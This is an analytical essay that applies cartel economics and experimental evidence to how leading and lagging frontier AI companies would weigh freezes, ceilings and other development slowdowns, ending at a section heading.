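# Why leading and lagging AI companies want different kinds of restraint

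## The claim, the basic ideas and the companies

A handful of companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of their employees think the competition between them runs too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the United States government to back an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even if people at these companies agree on slowing down, the companies' interests differ on what kind of slowdown it should be.

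The kind of restraint an AI company wants depends on its position in the race. The leader is the company with the most capable AI system at a given time. A follower, or laggard, also develops frontier AI, but its best system is less capable than the leader's. The lead is the gap between them, measured in capability or in the time the follower needs to catch up.

Restraint can take several forms. Under a freeze, every company stops advancing capability for a period. A speed limit restricts how fast every company can advance, and a ceiling restricts the capability level they can reach. People in the industry also speak of pacing, which means slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

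The claim about leading and lagging companies has three parts:

- A freeze keeps followers behind, because it holds the lead at whatever size it had on the day the freeze began.
- A ceiling erases the leader's advantage, because followers can go on climbing until they reach the level at which the leader had to stop.
- Companies disagree about how dangerous racing is, so they put different values on the safety that any of these rules would buy.

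If this is right, a slowdown that suits one company may ruin another, and an observer can learn little from an executive's support for "restraint" until the executive says which kind. Freezes and ceilings affect a company differently depending on whether it leads or lags. Companies also disagree about danger because their people hold different beliefs, which a company's rank does not determine.

### What AI restraint shares with a cartel

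A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to compete less, usually by charging a common high price or dividing up sales. Each member earns more when all keep to the agreement than when all compete. But a member can earn even more, for a while, by charging slightly less than the agreed price and taking the others' customers. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each has a reason to defect.

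Axios used the same term for AI. Development may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. The petition's signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single company can step back alone. The situation resembles a price cartel, except that the companies would be restraining capability rather than price competition. Each company gains if all hold back, but it could gain more by quietly training a stronger system while its rivals wait.

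Advocates of AI restraint, however, say they want to lower the risk of disaster, and much of the benefit would go to people outside the companies, whereas a price cartel seeks higher profits at its customers' expense. The petition also asks governments to take part, while price cartels normally hide from them. The benefit of restraint is harder to measure than a cartel's profits, because AI companies can only estimate the harm that a slowdown prevented, and two companies may arrive at very different estimates.

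A company can hold both aims at once. A leader that supports a freeze because it fears for public safety also keeps its lead. Cartel theory helps to work out which companies would accept which terms and which would break them. It doesn't address whether the restraint would be good for the world.

### Joining and cheating

An agreement among competitors works only if the parties want to join and, once they have joined, do not want to cheat.

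A party wants to join an agreement if it expects to do at least as well inside it as with no agreement. Economists call this the participation condition. The terms that meet every party's participation condition make up the bargaining range. If no such terms exist, the parties can't reach an agreement unless someone offers a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit that persuades a reluctant party to accept.

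Cheating, or deviation, means breaking an agreement for immediate gain while the others still keep it. Whether a company would sign an agreement is a separate question from whether it would keep it. A company far ahead might refuse a ceiling that it would have kept. A follower might sign a freeze because it fears losing the race outright, and then train a new model in secret.

The distinction between joining and cheating comes from the study of ordinary markets. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) lists the reasons economists expect unequal costs to hinder cartels. An efficient firm may decline to join because it already earns good profits under competition. If it does join, it may gain more from cheating and be harder for its rivals to punish. Firms with different costs also prefer different prices, so even firms that all want a cartel can fail to agree on its terms.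 The paper disputes part of this conventional view, but the distinction between joining and cheating still holds.

To study cheating, economists use repeated games, in which the same firms face the same choice period after period and can respond to what the others did before. Suppose that a firm earns *C* in each period while everyone keeps the agreement. If it cheats, it earns *D* for one period. The agreement then collapses, and the firm earns *P* in every later period. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *C*/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The firm therefore keeps the agreement if

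δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*)

If two equal firms share a market worth 100 a year in profit at the agreed price, each earns 50. A firm that cheats takes the whole 100 for one year, after which competition leaves both firms with no profit. The formula gives a critical discount factor of (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 1/2, as in Miklós-Thal's two-firm example. This is the lowest discount factor at which every party prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it. With a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 250 and cheating only 100. At 0.4, keeping it is worth about 83, so both firms would cheat.

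Two assumptions in this example fit AI badly. The first is the length of a period, meaning the time the others need to notice a breach and respond. Shops can see a rival's price at once, but an AI company may be able to hide a training run for months, and the longer the delay, the less the eventual punishment deters a breach.

The other assumption is that a cheat ends up with nothing. A seller that cuts its price loses the benefit as soon as the others match the cut, but a company that secretly trains a much stronger model still has the model after the agreement collapses, and its rivals need time to catch up. If this lead let the cheat go on earning 50 a year, the critical discount factor in the example would rise to 1, and no company that discounts the future at all would comply. So an AI agreement probably needs faster detection or harsher penalties than the simple cartel model suggests.

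### Four ways in which the companies differ

The example treats the two firms as equal. Real AI companies differ in their costs, capacity, position in the race and beliefs about risk, and each difference affects the two tests in its own way.

Cost is what a company spends to build and run a system of a given capability. A company with low costs does comparatively well under open competition and so has less reason to join an agreement. Outsiders mostly see prices rather than costs. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the price of completing one of its test tasks varied more than thirteenfold among ten leading models, from $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These prices depend on profit margins and on how much text a model generates, so they are weak evidence of what developers spend.

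Capacity, which for an AI company means computing power and money, works differently from cost. In an ordinary market, a firm with little spare capacity gains little by undercutting a cartel, because it cannot serve many new customers. It can also do little to punish another firm for cheating, because it cannot flood the market. Something similar should hold for AI. A company with large reserves of chips could restart training at full scale on the day an agreement collapsed, while a company that first had to raise money or rent computing power could not. The company with the chips therefore has more to gain from breaking the agreement, and it can retaliate more strongly if a rival breaks it.

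A company's position is its place relative to the leader. It need not match cost or capacity, since a follower can be richer than the leader and own more chips. The argument about freezes and ceilings depends on position, which can change much faster than a company's finances.

A firm's beliefs about risk enter the formula through *P*, its payoff after the agreement collapses. Suppose one of the two firms thinks an unrestrained race would do it harm worth 100 a year, so *P* is −100 instead of 0. Its critical discount factor falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and it will keep an agreement that an otherwise identical but less worried firm would break.

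Beliefs also vary within companies. Axios quoted three people at OpenAI in July 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao, a research scientist, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Because all three work at OpenAI, the company's position in the race cannot by itself explain why Gao describes a threat to survival and Altman describes a problem of timing.

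### Who leads in late 2026

By most public measures, Anthropic led in November 2026, with OpenAI close behind and Google third. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability into an Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65 points on this index. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Fable 5.2, and a day later its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's latest model third, with 61 points.

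The order had been quite different on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google. By 28 October, Google had moved from seventh place to first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 59 points to Google's model, which only selected users could try. Anthropic retook first place within weeks.

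Some of this movement came from changes in the tests. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Argon model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. Four weeks later, on a revised version of the index, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Any agreement that refers to a capability level would need a way to measure it, and the choice of measure can decide who counts as the leader.

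Those two models also hold the top places on the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

Leads at the top are also short. Before Fable 5.2 appeared, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress. That figure may be too precise, since Epoch's margins of error for several earlier models span three to five points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)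 found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, as of July 2026, had lasted a little over three months. A company that negotiates a one-year freeze while in the lead could easily have fallen behind by the end of that year without the freeze.

The gap to companies further back is larger. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

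All these figures describe models that outsiders have been able to test. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and said the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, was not released publicly either, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that this kept independent testers from evaluating it. Even a public model's score can be misleading. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled roughly 8 percent of the tasks as a fallback. Each company knows its own best system but has to guess at the others', so talks about a freeze or a ceiling could begin without agreement on who is ahead or by how much.

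## What cartel theory says about unequal firms

Competition authorities have to judge whether a merger will make it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices high. That depends partly on how equal those firms would be, so economists have studied inequality among competitors closely. Much of their work concerns tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The same reasoning applies to an explicit cartel whose agreement no court will enforce, and to an AI agreement that the companies would have to police themselves.

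Most of these economists conclude that inequality hinders collusion. There are exceptions, though, and some of them bear on AI.

### Why unequal firms find it hard to collude

Firms with different costs want different prices. If demand falls evenly from 100 units at a price of zero to nothing at a price of 1, a monopolist with no costs would charge 0.50, while one that spent 0.20 on each unit would charge 0.60. A cartel of these two firms would have to agree on one price and on how to divide the sales. Equal firms can split the market in half, but unequal firms have no such obvious division. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission, that production would cost least if the low-cost firm made most of the sales. The other firms would be unlikely to accept that without getting something in return.

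An efficient firm also needs a deal less than its rival does. In a simpler market, customers buy 10 units at any price up to 1, and one firm produces at no cost while its rival spends 0.20 a unit. If they agree on a price of 1 and sell 5 units each, the low-cost firm earns 5 and its rival earns 4. Without an agreement, the low-cost firm can charge just under 0.20, take every customer and still earn almost 2, while its rival earns nothing. If the rival's costs were above 0.50 a unit, the low-cost firm would earn more by undercutting it than by joining the cartel on equal terms, so it would refuse to join on those terms.

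The low-cost firm also gains more from cheating. It can raise its profit from 5 to 10 by slightly undercutting the agreed price, while its rival can raise its own only from 4 to 8. The low-cost firm is also harder to punish, because punishment reduces its profit to 2 but reduces its rival's to zero. The critical discount factor is therefore (10 − 5)/(10 − 2), or about 0.63, for the low-cost firm and 0.5 for its rival.

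The cartel can reduce the problem by giving the low-cost firm more of the market. If that firm gets 56 percent of sales instead of half, its critical discount factor drops to about 0.56. But the rival's rises to the same figure, because it has a smaller share to lose. Any further shift would tempt the rival to cheat.

Firms may differ in patience too. Ivaldi and colleagues describe three firms with equal costs, one of which cares much less about the future than the others. If the two patient firms have a discount factor of 0.8, each needs at least 20 percent of the market to keep to the agreement. That leaves at most 60 percent for the impatient firm, and if its discount factor is below 0.4, it will cheat even with that share. An AI company that is running out of money might be in a similar position.

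### A market with limited capacity

In the next example, which uses the model from *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003), the firms differ in capacity rather than cost. Customers again buy 10 units at any price up to 1, and neither firm has any costs. Together the firms can produce 14 units. They agree to charge 1 and divide the 10 units in proportion to their capacities. If either cheats, they return to ordinary competition permanently.

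| Capacities | Firm | Agreed profit | Profit when cheating | Profit under competition | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | Either firm | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | Larger firm | 7.14 | 10 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 4 | Smaller firm | 2.86 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.71 |

A firm that cheats undercuts the agreed price by a tiny amount and sells everything it can produce. Under competition, if the capacities are 10 and 4, the smaller firm can serve only 4 of the 10 units demanded, so the larger firm can charge the full price of 1 for the other 6 and earn 6. It will never charge less than 0.60, since at that price it would earn only 6 even if it served the whole market. The smaller firm can therefore sell its 4 units at just under 0.60 and earn 2.4. If both firms have a capacity of 7, each can count on 3 units that its rival cannot serve, so each earns 3. These profits are averages,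 because prices in such markets keep shifting.

Inequality thus raises the critical discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.71. It also reduces the extra earnings from colluding rather than competing, from 67 percent for two equal firms to 19 percent for the unequal firms.

The unequal cartel is easiest to keep when the firms' shares of sales match their shares of capacity. Both firms must comply, so the higher of their two critical discount factors determines whether the cartel can last. If the larger firm sold 7.5 units instead of 7.14, its critical discount factor would fall to about 0.63, but the smaller firm's would rise to 0.94. If the larger firm sold 7 units, its own would rise to 0.75.

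Compte and colleagues derive a general rule from the same reasoning. As long as the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's capacity divided by total capacity, which is 7/14 in the equal case here and 10/14 in the unequal one. Punishments harsher than a return to competition might narrow the gap between the two cases, but they cannot close it. Compte and colleagues prove that, with two firms and this much capacity, no punishment can sustain full collusion at a discount factor of 0.5 if the smaller firm has less than half the capacity of the larger. To hurt a small rival, the large firm would have to keep its own prices low too, which it may be unwilling to do.

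The rule changes when capacity is plentiful. Suppose three firms can together produce 30 units, three times what customers want. With capacities of 10 units each, their critical discount factor is about 0.67. With capacities of 20, 5 and 5, it falls to 0.5. The largest firm's extra capacity is no use to it, because it can't sell more than 10 units even by cheating. The two small firms can still serve the whole market and drive its profit to zero. So inequality does the most harm to a cartel when the large firm's rivals are too small to serve the market without it.

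### Which firm is tempted to cheat

In the model used by Compte and colleagues, the main difficulty is keeping the largest firm from cheating. Moving some of its capacity to the other firms would reduce what it could gain by cheating and give them more power to punish it.

*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) also found that inequality hinders collusion, but for partly different reasons. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) compares the two sets of results. In Vasconcelos' model, firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge, and each owns a share of an asset that lowers its costs. The smallest firm has the strongest incentive to break the agreement, while the largest has the strongest incentive to abandon the punishment after another firm breaks the agreement.

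The disagreement comes from what a small firm can do when it cheats. With a fixed capacity of 4, it can add little more than one unit to its sales. In Vasconcelos' model, it can keep expanding at a rising cost, and because its agreed share is small, it has most of the market left to gain. A price collapse hurts the largest firm most, so that firm may prefer to forgive a cheat.

Which AI company would be hardest to hold to an agreement depends largely on how quickly a small developer could expand. If it can use only the chips it already owns, the company with the most spare computing power is the likelier cheat. A small developer that can rent chips or copy other companies' methods may be harder to restrain.

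### Harsher punishments and side payments

The difficulty of punishing an efficient firm depends partly on assuming that the others return to ordinary competition when it cheats. Miklós-Thal shows that they can punish it more harshly. In the earlier example, with costs of zero and 0.20, the high-cost firm could respond to cheating by offering its goods at a price of zero. The low-cost firm would have to match that price to keep its customers. If every customer then bought from the low-cost firm, that firm would make no profit, and the high-cost firm would avoid a loss because it made no sales. This threat lowers the low-cost firm's critical discount factor from 0.63 to 0.5, the value it would have if costs were equal.

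The threat is risky, since the high-cost firm would lose 0.20 on every unit it did sell. Miklós-Thal concedes that some readers will find this feature unattractive and offers two remedies. With three or more firms, the others can take turns holding the price down. With only two, they can keep the price war short and then resume collusion, which rewards the high-cost firm for seeing it through.

Even so, unequal firms find it harder to collude on the most profitable terms. When both firms sell, the price under those terms is higher than the low-cost firm would choose for itself. If that firm cheats, it gains its rival's customers and can also lower its price to the level it prefers. So in Miklós-Thal's model, unequal firms can sustain some collusion as easily as equal firms can, but they must be more patient to sustain the most profitable kind.

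If the firms can make side payments, the low-cost firm can make all the sales and pay its rival to stay idle. In the example, this raises their joint profit from 9 to 10. With the harshest punishments, the critical discount factor falls to about 0.44, which is lower than for two equal firms. The high-cost firm now has less reason to cheat, because it would give up a share of the profit from low-cost production to produce at its own higher cost. Miklós-Thal finds that cost differences generally help a cartel whose members can make side payments.

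But this depends on the punishment. If cheating leads only to ordinary competition, the low-cost firm still earns its 2 a year. The two effects then cancel out in this example, and the critical discount factor is 0.5.

Antitrust law normally forbids side payments between competitors, though some cartels have made them anyway. Members of the worldwide lysine cartel, for instance, compensated one another through sales between firms. An AI agreement with government backing could include side payments openly. A leader might then pay a follower to accept a freeze, or a follower might pay a leader to accept a ceiling. The theory suggests that such payments would matter most when the companies were least alike.

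### Moderate inequality and partial cartels

Someone also has to run a cartel. *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2007) assumes that running one has a fixed cost, which the firms cannot share and the largest has to bear. The cost may come from monitoring members or dealing with firms outside the cartel. In a European cartel for insulated heating pipes, the engineering company ABB bore most of the cost, and once tried to drive an outsider, Powerpipe, into bankruptcy.

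When collusion carries such a cost, moderate inequality can be best for a cartel. If the firms are equal, it may be that none gains enough from collusion to cover the cost. If they are very unequal, the smallest firm cheats. With moderate inequality, the largest firm gains enough to cover the cost and the smallest still complies.

But the result depends on how the cartel divides its gains. It holds if the firms maximise their joint profit, or if they all raise their prices by the same amount. Ganslandt and colleagues find that if the firms instead keep their market shares constant, the large firm's benefit shrinks as inequality grows, and inequality does even more harm than it would without the fixed cost. Something similar may be true of AI. A leader might pay to inspect its rivals' data centres if the rule preserved its lead, but it would have less reason to do so if it would lose that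 lead.

Unequal firms can also settle for less than full collusion. *Imperfect collusion in an asymmetric duopoly* (Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita, 2018) studies two firms that cannot pay each other. A full cartel would move production to the efficient firm. If the cost difference is large enough, the inefficient firm would earn less than under open competition, so it is the one that refuses to join. Yet the two firms can always sustain some milder restraint, however different their costs are. The inefficient firm determines how much restraint is possible, and that amount shrinks as the cost difference grows. By analogy, very unequal AI companies might sustain a modest slowdown even if they could not sustain a full stop.

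A cartel can also leave some firms out. In the model Bos and Harrington use, a small firm that joins has to cut its sales but adds almost nothing to the cartel's power over prices. It earns more by staying outside, charging slightly less than the cartel and selling all it can produce. Sufficiently small firms therefore never join, but the largest firms can form a stable cartel if they are patient enough.

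One of Bos and Harrington's examples, scaled up by a hundred, has two firms with capacities of 40, three with 20 and three with 10. Demand falls evenly from 100 units at a price of 0 to none at a price of 1, and there are no costs. The two largest firms form a cartel and set a price of 0.05. Each earns about 0.13, while a firm with a capacity of 20 earns 1.00 by staying outside. If the outsider joined, the price would rise to 0.15, but it would sell only 3 units and earn 0.45. If two of the firms with a capacity of 20 merged, however, the new firm would earn 2.08 inside the cartel and 2.00 outside it, so it would join.

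Bos and Harrington take each firm's capacity as given. Zhao (2016), in *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity*, lets firms choose their capacity and finds that the most productive firms may stay out as well, leaving a cartel of firms in the middle. AI companies are constantly adding computing power, so the leaders may not be the ones to form a coalition.

### What carries over to AI

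Several of these ideas apply to AI with little change. A leader that expects to do well in an open race will ask for better terms, and followers with little computing power cannot do much to punish it. The results on market shares may also apply. In the example with capacities of 10 and 4, the cartel is easiest to keep when the larger firm stays larger. If the larger firm sold 6 units and the smaller 4, the larger would earn no more than under competition, and any firm that discounts the future would cheat. This suggests that a leader should find it easier to keep to a freeze, which leaves it ahead, than to a ceiling.

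The economists Garrod and Olczak note that the main models of unequal firms all assume that rivals see cheating immediately. This assumption fits AI poorly because a company may be able to hide a training run.

Innovation also makes collusion harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two equal firms, one of which may make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. If the chance of this in each period is ρ, the critical discount factor is 1/[2(1 − ρ)]. It rises from 0.5 when ρ is zero to about 0.63 when ρ is 20 percent. At 50 percent it reaches 1, making collusion impossible for any firm that discounts the future. The firms put less weight on future punishment because they may not be around to suffer it. In this model cheating doesn't affect the chance of a breakthrough, but in AI cheating would often mean trying for the breakthrough, which makes the temptation stronger.

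Retaliation also works differently in AI. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that a punishment deters cheating only if the other firms would really carry it out. A price war costs firms money but benefits their customers. To punish a cheat in AI, the other companies would probably have to start racing again, and a company that joined the agreement because it feared the race would be adding to the danger. That fear gives it a reason to keep the agreement, but may also make its threats to retaliate less believable.

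Most of these models hold the firms' positions fixed, which is their biggest difference from an AI race. In the models, a firm that keeps the agreement this year faces the same choice next year. In an AI race, restraint now changes who is ahead later. Suppose the firms with capacities of 10 and 4 sign an agreement that allows the smaller one to build more capacity. For simplicity, suppose its capacity jumps to match the larger firm's after some years, and from then on each firm sells 5 units. Suppose also that under open competition the larger firm would have kept its lead and gone on earning 6 a year.

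At a discount factor of 0.8, the larger firm would keep the agreement if positions never changed, since 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.71. But open competition is worth 30 to it in total, while an agreement that lets its rival catch up after one year is worth only about 27. It would join only if catching up took at least three years. Cheating in the first year would be worth 34, so the firm would comply that year only if catching up took at least nine years. Even then, it would do better to cheat a year later, when eight years remained. A leader that can see its rival catching up will therefore break the agreement before that happens, unless something besides lost profits deters it.

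This assumes that the leader could keep its lead by racing. If the smaller firm would catch up after a year anyway, open competition would be worth only 6 to the larger firm, because two firms that can each serve the whole market compete away their profits. The agreement would still be worth about 27 and cheating only 10, so the larger firm would join the agreement and keep to it. First place in AI has recently changed hands within weeks, so a leader's attitude to a ceiling may depend less on its current rank than on how long it expects to stay ahead.

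## What laboratory markets and real cartels show

Economists can't easily check in real markets whether inequality between firms makes collusion harder, because cartels hide and firms that collude without communicating leave little evidence. Some economists therefore run laboratory experiments in which participants, usually students, play firms that compete over many periods and earn money according to their profits. In these experiments, unequal firms generally cooperate less than equal ones when they can't talk to each other. Unequal firms cooperate much more when they can talk, though, and many of the cartels that authorities have caught had very unequal members.

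### Unequal firms that cannot talk

In *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) had pairs of participants, acting as firms, choose how much to produce in each of at least 35 periods. The more a pair produced, the lower the price. Both firms had low costs in 19 pairs, both had high costs in 21, and one had lower costs than the other in 25. The unequal pairs cooperated less and took longer to settle on steady output levels.

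Mason (2018) re-examined the data in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* to see which firm was the obstacle to collusion. Two low-cost firms would each produce 32 units under competition, or 24 if they maximised their joint profit. Participants in these pairs settled at about 29 each. In the unequal pairs, the low-cost firm would produce 36 units under competition and its rival 24. Participants settled at about 33 and 24.5, so only the low-cost firm produced less than it would under competition.

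At those outputs, the low-cost firm's restraint leaves it with a profit of about 53 a period in the units of Mason's model, slightly less than the 54 it would earn under competition. Its rival's profit rises from 24 to about 27. Mason suggests that participants may have disliked earning different amounts, or that those with high costs were less patient.

The finding about the high-cost firm is fairly weak, however. Mason's estimate of its output has a standard error of more than four units, so it may also have restrained its output a little. The evidence is clearer that the unequal pairs together achieved very little restraint.

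A firm that doesn't know its rival's costs can't tell what the rival would accept, so better information might help firms cooperate. *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets* (Mason and Phillips, 1997) compared pairs who knew how profitable both firms were with pairs who each knew only their own firm's profitability. Equal firms cooperated more with full information. Unequal firms produced the same total either way, although the low-cost firm's share was larger with full information.

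In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2008) varied firms' capacity rather than their costs. The 300 simulated customers would each buy one unit at any price up to 100. The firms had no costs and could produce 402 units between them. Participants set prices for at least 30 periods without talking to each other, in six markets of each type. The average prices below leave out the first ten periods, when participants were still learning.

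| Capacities | Average price | Price predicted under competition | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134 and 134 | 64.69 | 32.00 | 0.33 |
| 160, 134 and 108 | 43.56 | 47.91 | 0.40 |
| 201 and 201 | 78.44 | 66.00 | 0.50 |
| 268 and 134 | 73.39 | 83.00 | 0.67 |

For a given number of firms, inequality lowered the price by about 12 points on average. Most of that comes from the markets with three firms. With two firms the gap was only five points, which could plausibly be due to chance. The theory also poorly predicted the effect of the number of firms. Three equal firms have a lower critical discount factor than two, so they should find it easier to collude, but they charged less.

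Even the equal firms did not behave much like a cartel. All the firms in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two periods in a row. Fonseca and Normann therefore warn against treating the high prices in markets with equal firms as proof of collusion. They are more confident that unequal firms competed harder.

### What talking changes

In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) put participants in pairs to act as competing firms and let some of them communicate. In equal pairs, each firm could make 12 units cheaply, while in unequal pairs one could make 18 and the other six. In one version, each firm could announce a price before setting one, but did not have to stick to it. In another, the firms could chat online for a minute before each period. Each combination of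 costs and communication had 12 or 13 pairs. Competition would produce a price of 54 or 55, while a price of 102 would give the highest joint profit.

Without communication, prices in periods 21 to 40 averaged 69.5 in the equal pairs and 63.0 in the unequal ones. This gap could also be due to chance. Announcements raised prices by about 10 points in the equal pairs and 8 in the unequal ones.

But only the equal pairs seem to have learned to coordinate. In the second half of the experiment, they charged the same high price almost 45 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when they could not make announcements. Four of the 12 equal pairs earned high and steady profits, and none of the unequal pairs did. Harrington and colleagues suggest that unequal firms, which have no obvious way to divide the customers, can't agree on a division just by announcing prices. The evidence is only suggestive,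 because the improvement among equal pairs was not statistically significant and five of the 12 stayed close to competitive prices.

When participants could chat, they coordinated on high prices whether or not the firms were equal, and so did groups of four equal firms. Chat therefore made the biggest difference in the markets where announcements had been least effective.

Bargaining was unusually easy in this experiment, though, because both firms preferred the same price, 102. If they charged it and split the customers evenly, each would earn 1,152 more per period than under competition, even in the unequal pairs. They had little to argue about except whether to trust each other. Companies that disagree over whether to have a freeze or a ceiling would find bargaining much harder.

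Fischer and Normann (2018), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, studied pairs of firms with conflicting interests over terms. The two firms had different costs, chose how much to produce and could not pay each other. They competed when they could not communicate, but when they could, the inefficient firms gained at the efficient firms' expense. The efficient firms did better when participants had won that role in a contest than when it was assigned by chance. Participants may have felt that an earned advantage justified a larger share. An AI leader would presumably say that it had earned its lead, and this result suggests that its rivals might give that argument some weight.

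### Why so many cartels have unequal members

If inequality makes collusion harder, most cartels should consist of a few similar firms. European officials seem to have expected tacit collusion to follow this pattern. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, summarise their study with Coles of 25 mergers that the European Commission blocked or allowed only on conditions between 1990 and 2004. Of the 222 markets affected, the Commission intervened in 29 because it expected the remaining firms to collude tacitly, and in 89 because it expected a single firm to dominate.

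The market shares of the two largest firms alone predicted 79 percent of the Commission's decisions. For example, if a merger would leave the largest firm with 45 percent of the market, the Commission typically expected tacit collusion only if the second-largest would have more than 35 percent. But these decisions are evidence of what officials believed, and officials who accepted the standard theory would have made the same decisions even if the theory were wrong.

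The cartels the Commission prosecuted look very different. Davies and Olczak examined 41 of them from 1990 to 2006 and found that the median cartel had five members. Only five of the 41 had market shares that would have led the Commission to expect tacit collusion after a merger. In one common type, the largest member made about half the cartel's sales and the next largest made 20 percent or less.

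Other research on cartels is no clearer. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed it in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and, according to Ganslandt and colleagues, found that cost differences had ambiguous effects on cartel stability.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers see only the cartels that were caught. Two or three similar firms might be better at avoiding detection, so the records may contain too few equal cartels. Market shares are also an imperfect measure of inequality. A cartel can decide how to divide its sales, so members with similar costs and capacities may have unequal shares.

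But detection can't be the whole explanation. Garrod and Olczak (2016), in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, point out that legal cartels, which had no reason to hide, don't fit the standard theory well either. They argue that firms form cartels mainly where silent collusion works badly. Cartel members risk large fines, and two similar firms that can keep prices high without talking have little reason to take that risk.

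In their model, demand varies and each firm sees only its own sales. A firm that sells less than usual can't tell whether demand is weak or a rival has secretly cut its price. Suppose two firms can each produce 50 units, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100. At a common price, each sells between 40 and 50 units. If one undercuts the other, it sells 50 and its rival sells between 30 and 50. The rival can be sure of the cheating if it sells fewer than 40 units, which happens half the time.

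Now suppose the capacities are 80 and 20. The larger firm normally sells between 64 and 80 units. If the smaller firm undercuts it, the larger one sells between 60 and 80, so it can be sure of the cheating only a fifth of the time. Small firms can cheat unnoticed because they take so few of their rivals' customers.

Because of this uncertainty, firms that collude silently have to start a price war when sales are low, even if nobody has cheated. Firms in a cartel can avoid these wars by showing each other their sales figures. Garrod and Olczak find that inequality makes both kinds of collusion harder. But it also reduces the profits from silent collusion, so the smaller the smallest firm is, the more the firms gain by forming a cartel, and two equal firms gain the least. This would explain why inequality can hinder collusion and still be common among cartels.

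Laboratory evidence supports the general idea, though most of it concerns the number of firms rather than inequality between them. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets of two, four and six equal firms. Without chat, pairs reached the most profitable output 23 percent of the time, while groups of four and six never did. With chat, pairs reached it 63 percent of the time, groups of four 67 percent and groups of six 49 percent, so the larger groups gained the most profit from talking. In an earlier experiment with firms that set prices, Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that talking raised profits for any number of firms, but that medium-sized groups gained most. Harrington and colleagues' result for unequal pairs is consistent with these findings.

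If this argument holds for AI, companies in very different positions would need explicit terms and a way to check each other's conduct, while two companies close together at the front might manage some restraint without either. A small developer's breach would probably be the hardest to notice if the others could judge only from their own results, because a small developer that secretly trained a stronger model might take no customers from anyone until it released the model.

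### Small firms inside and outside cartels

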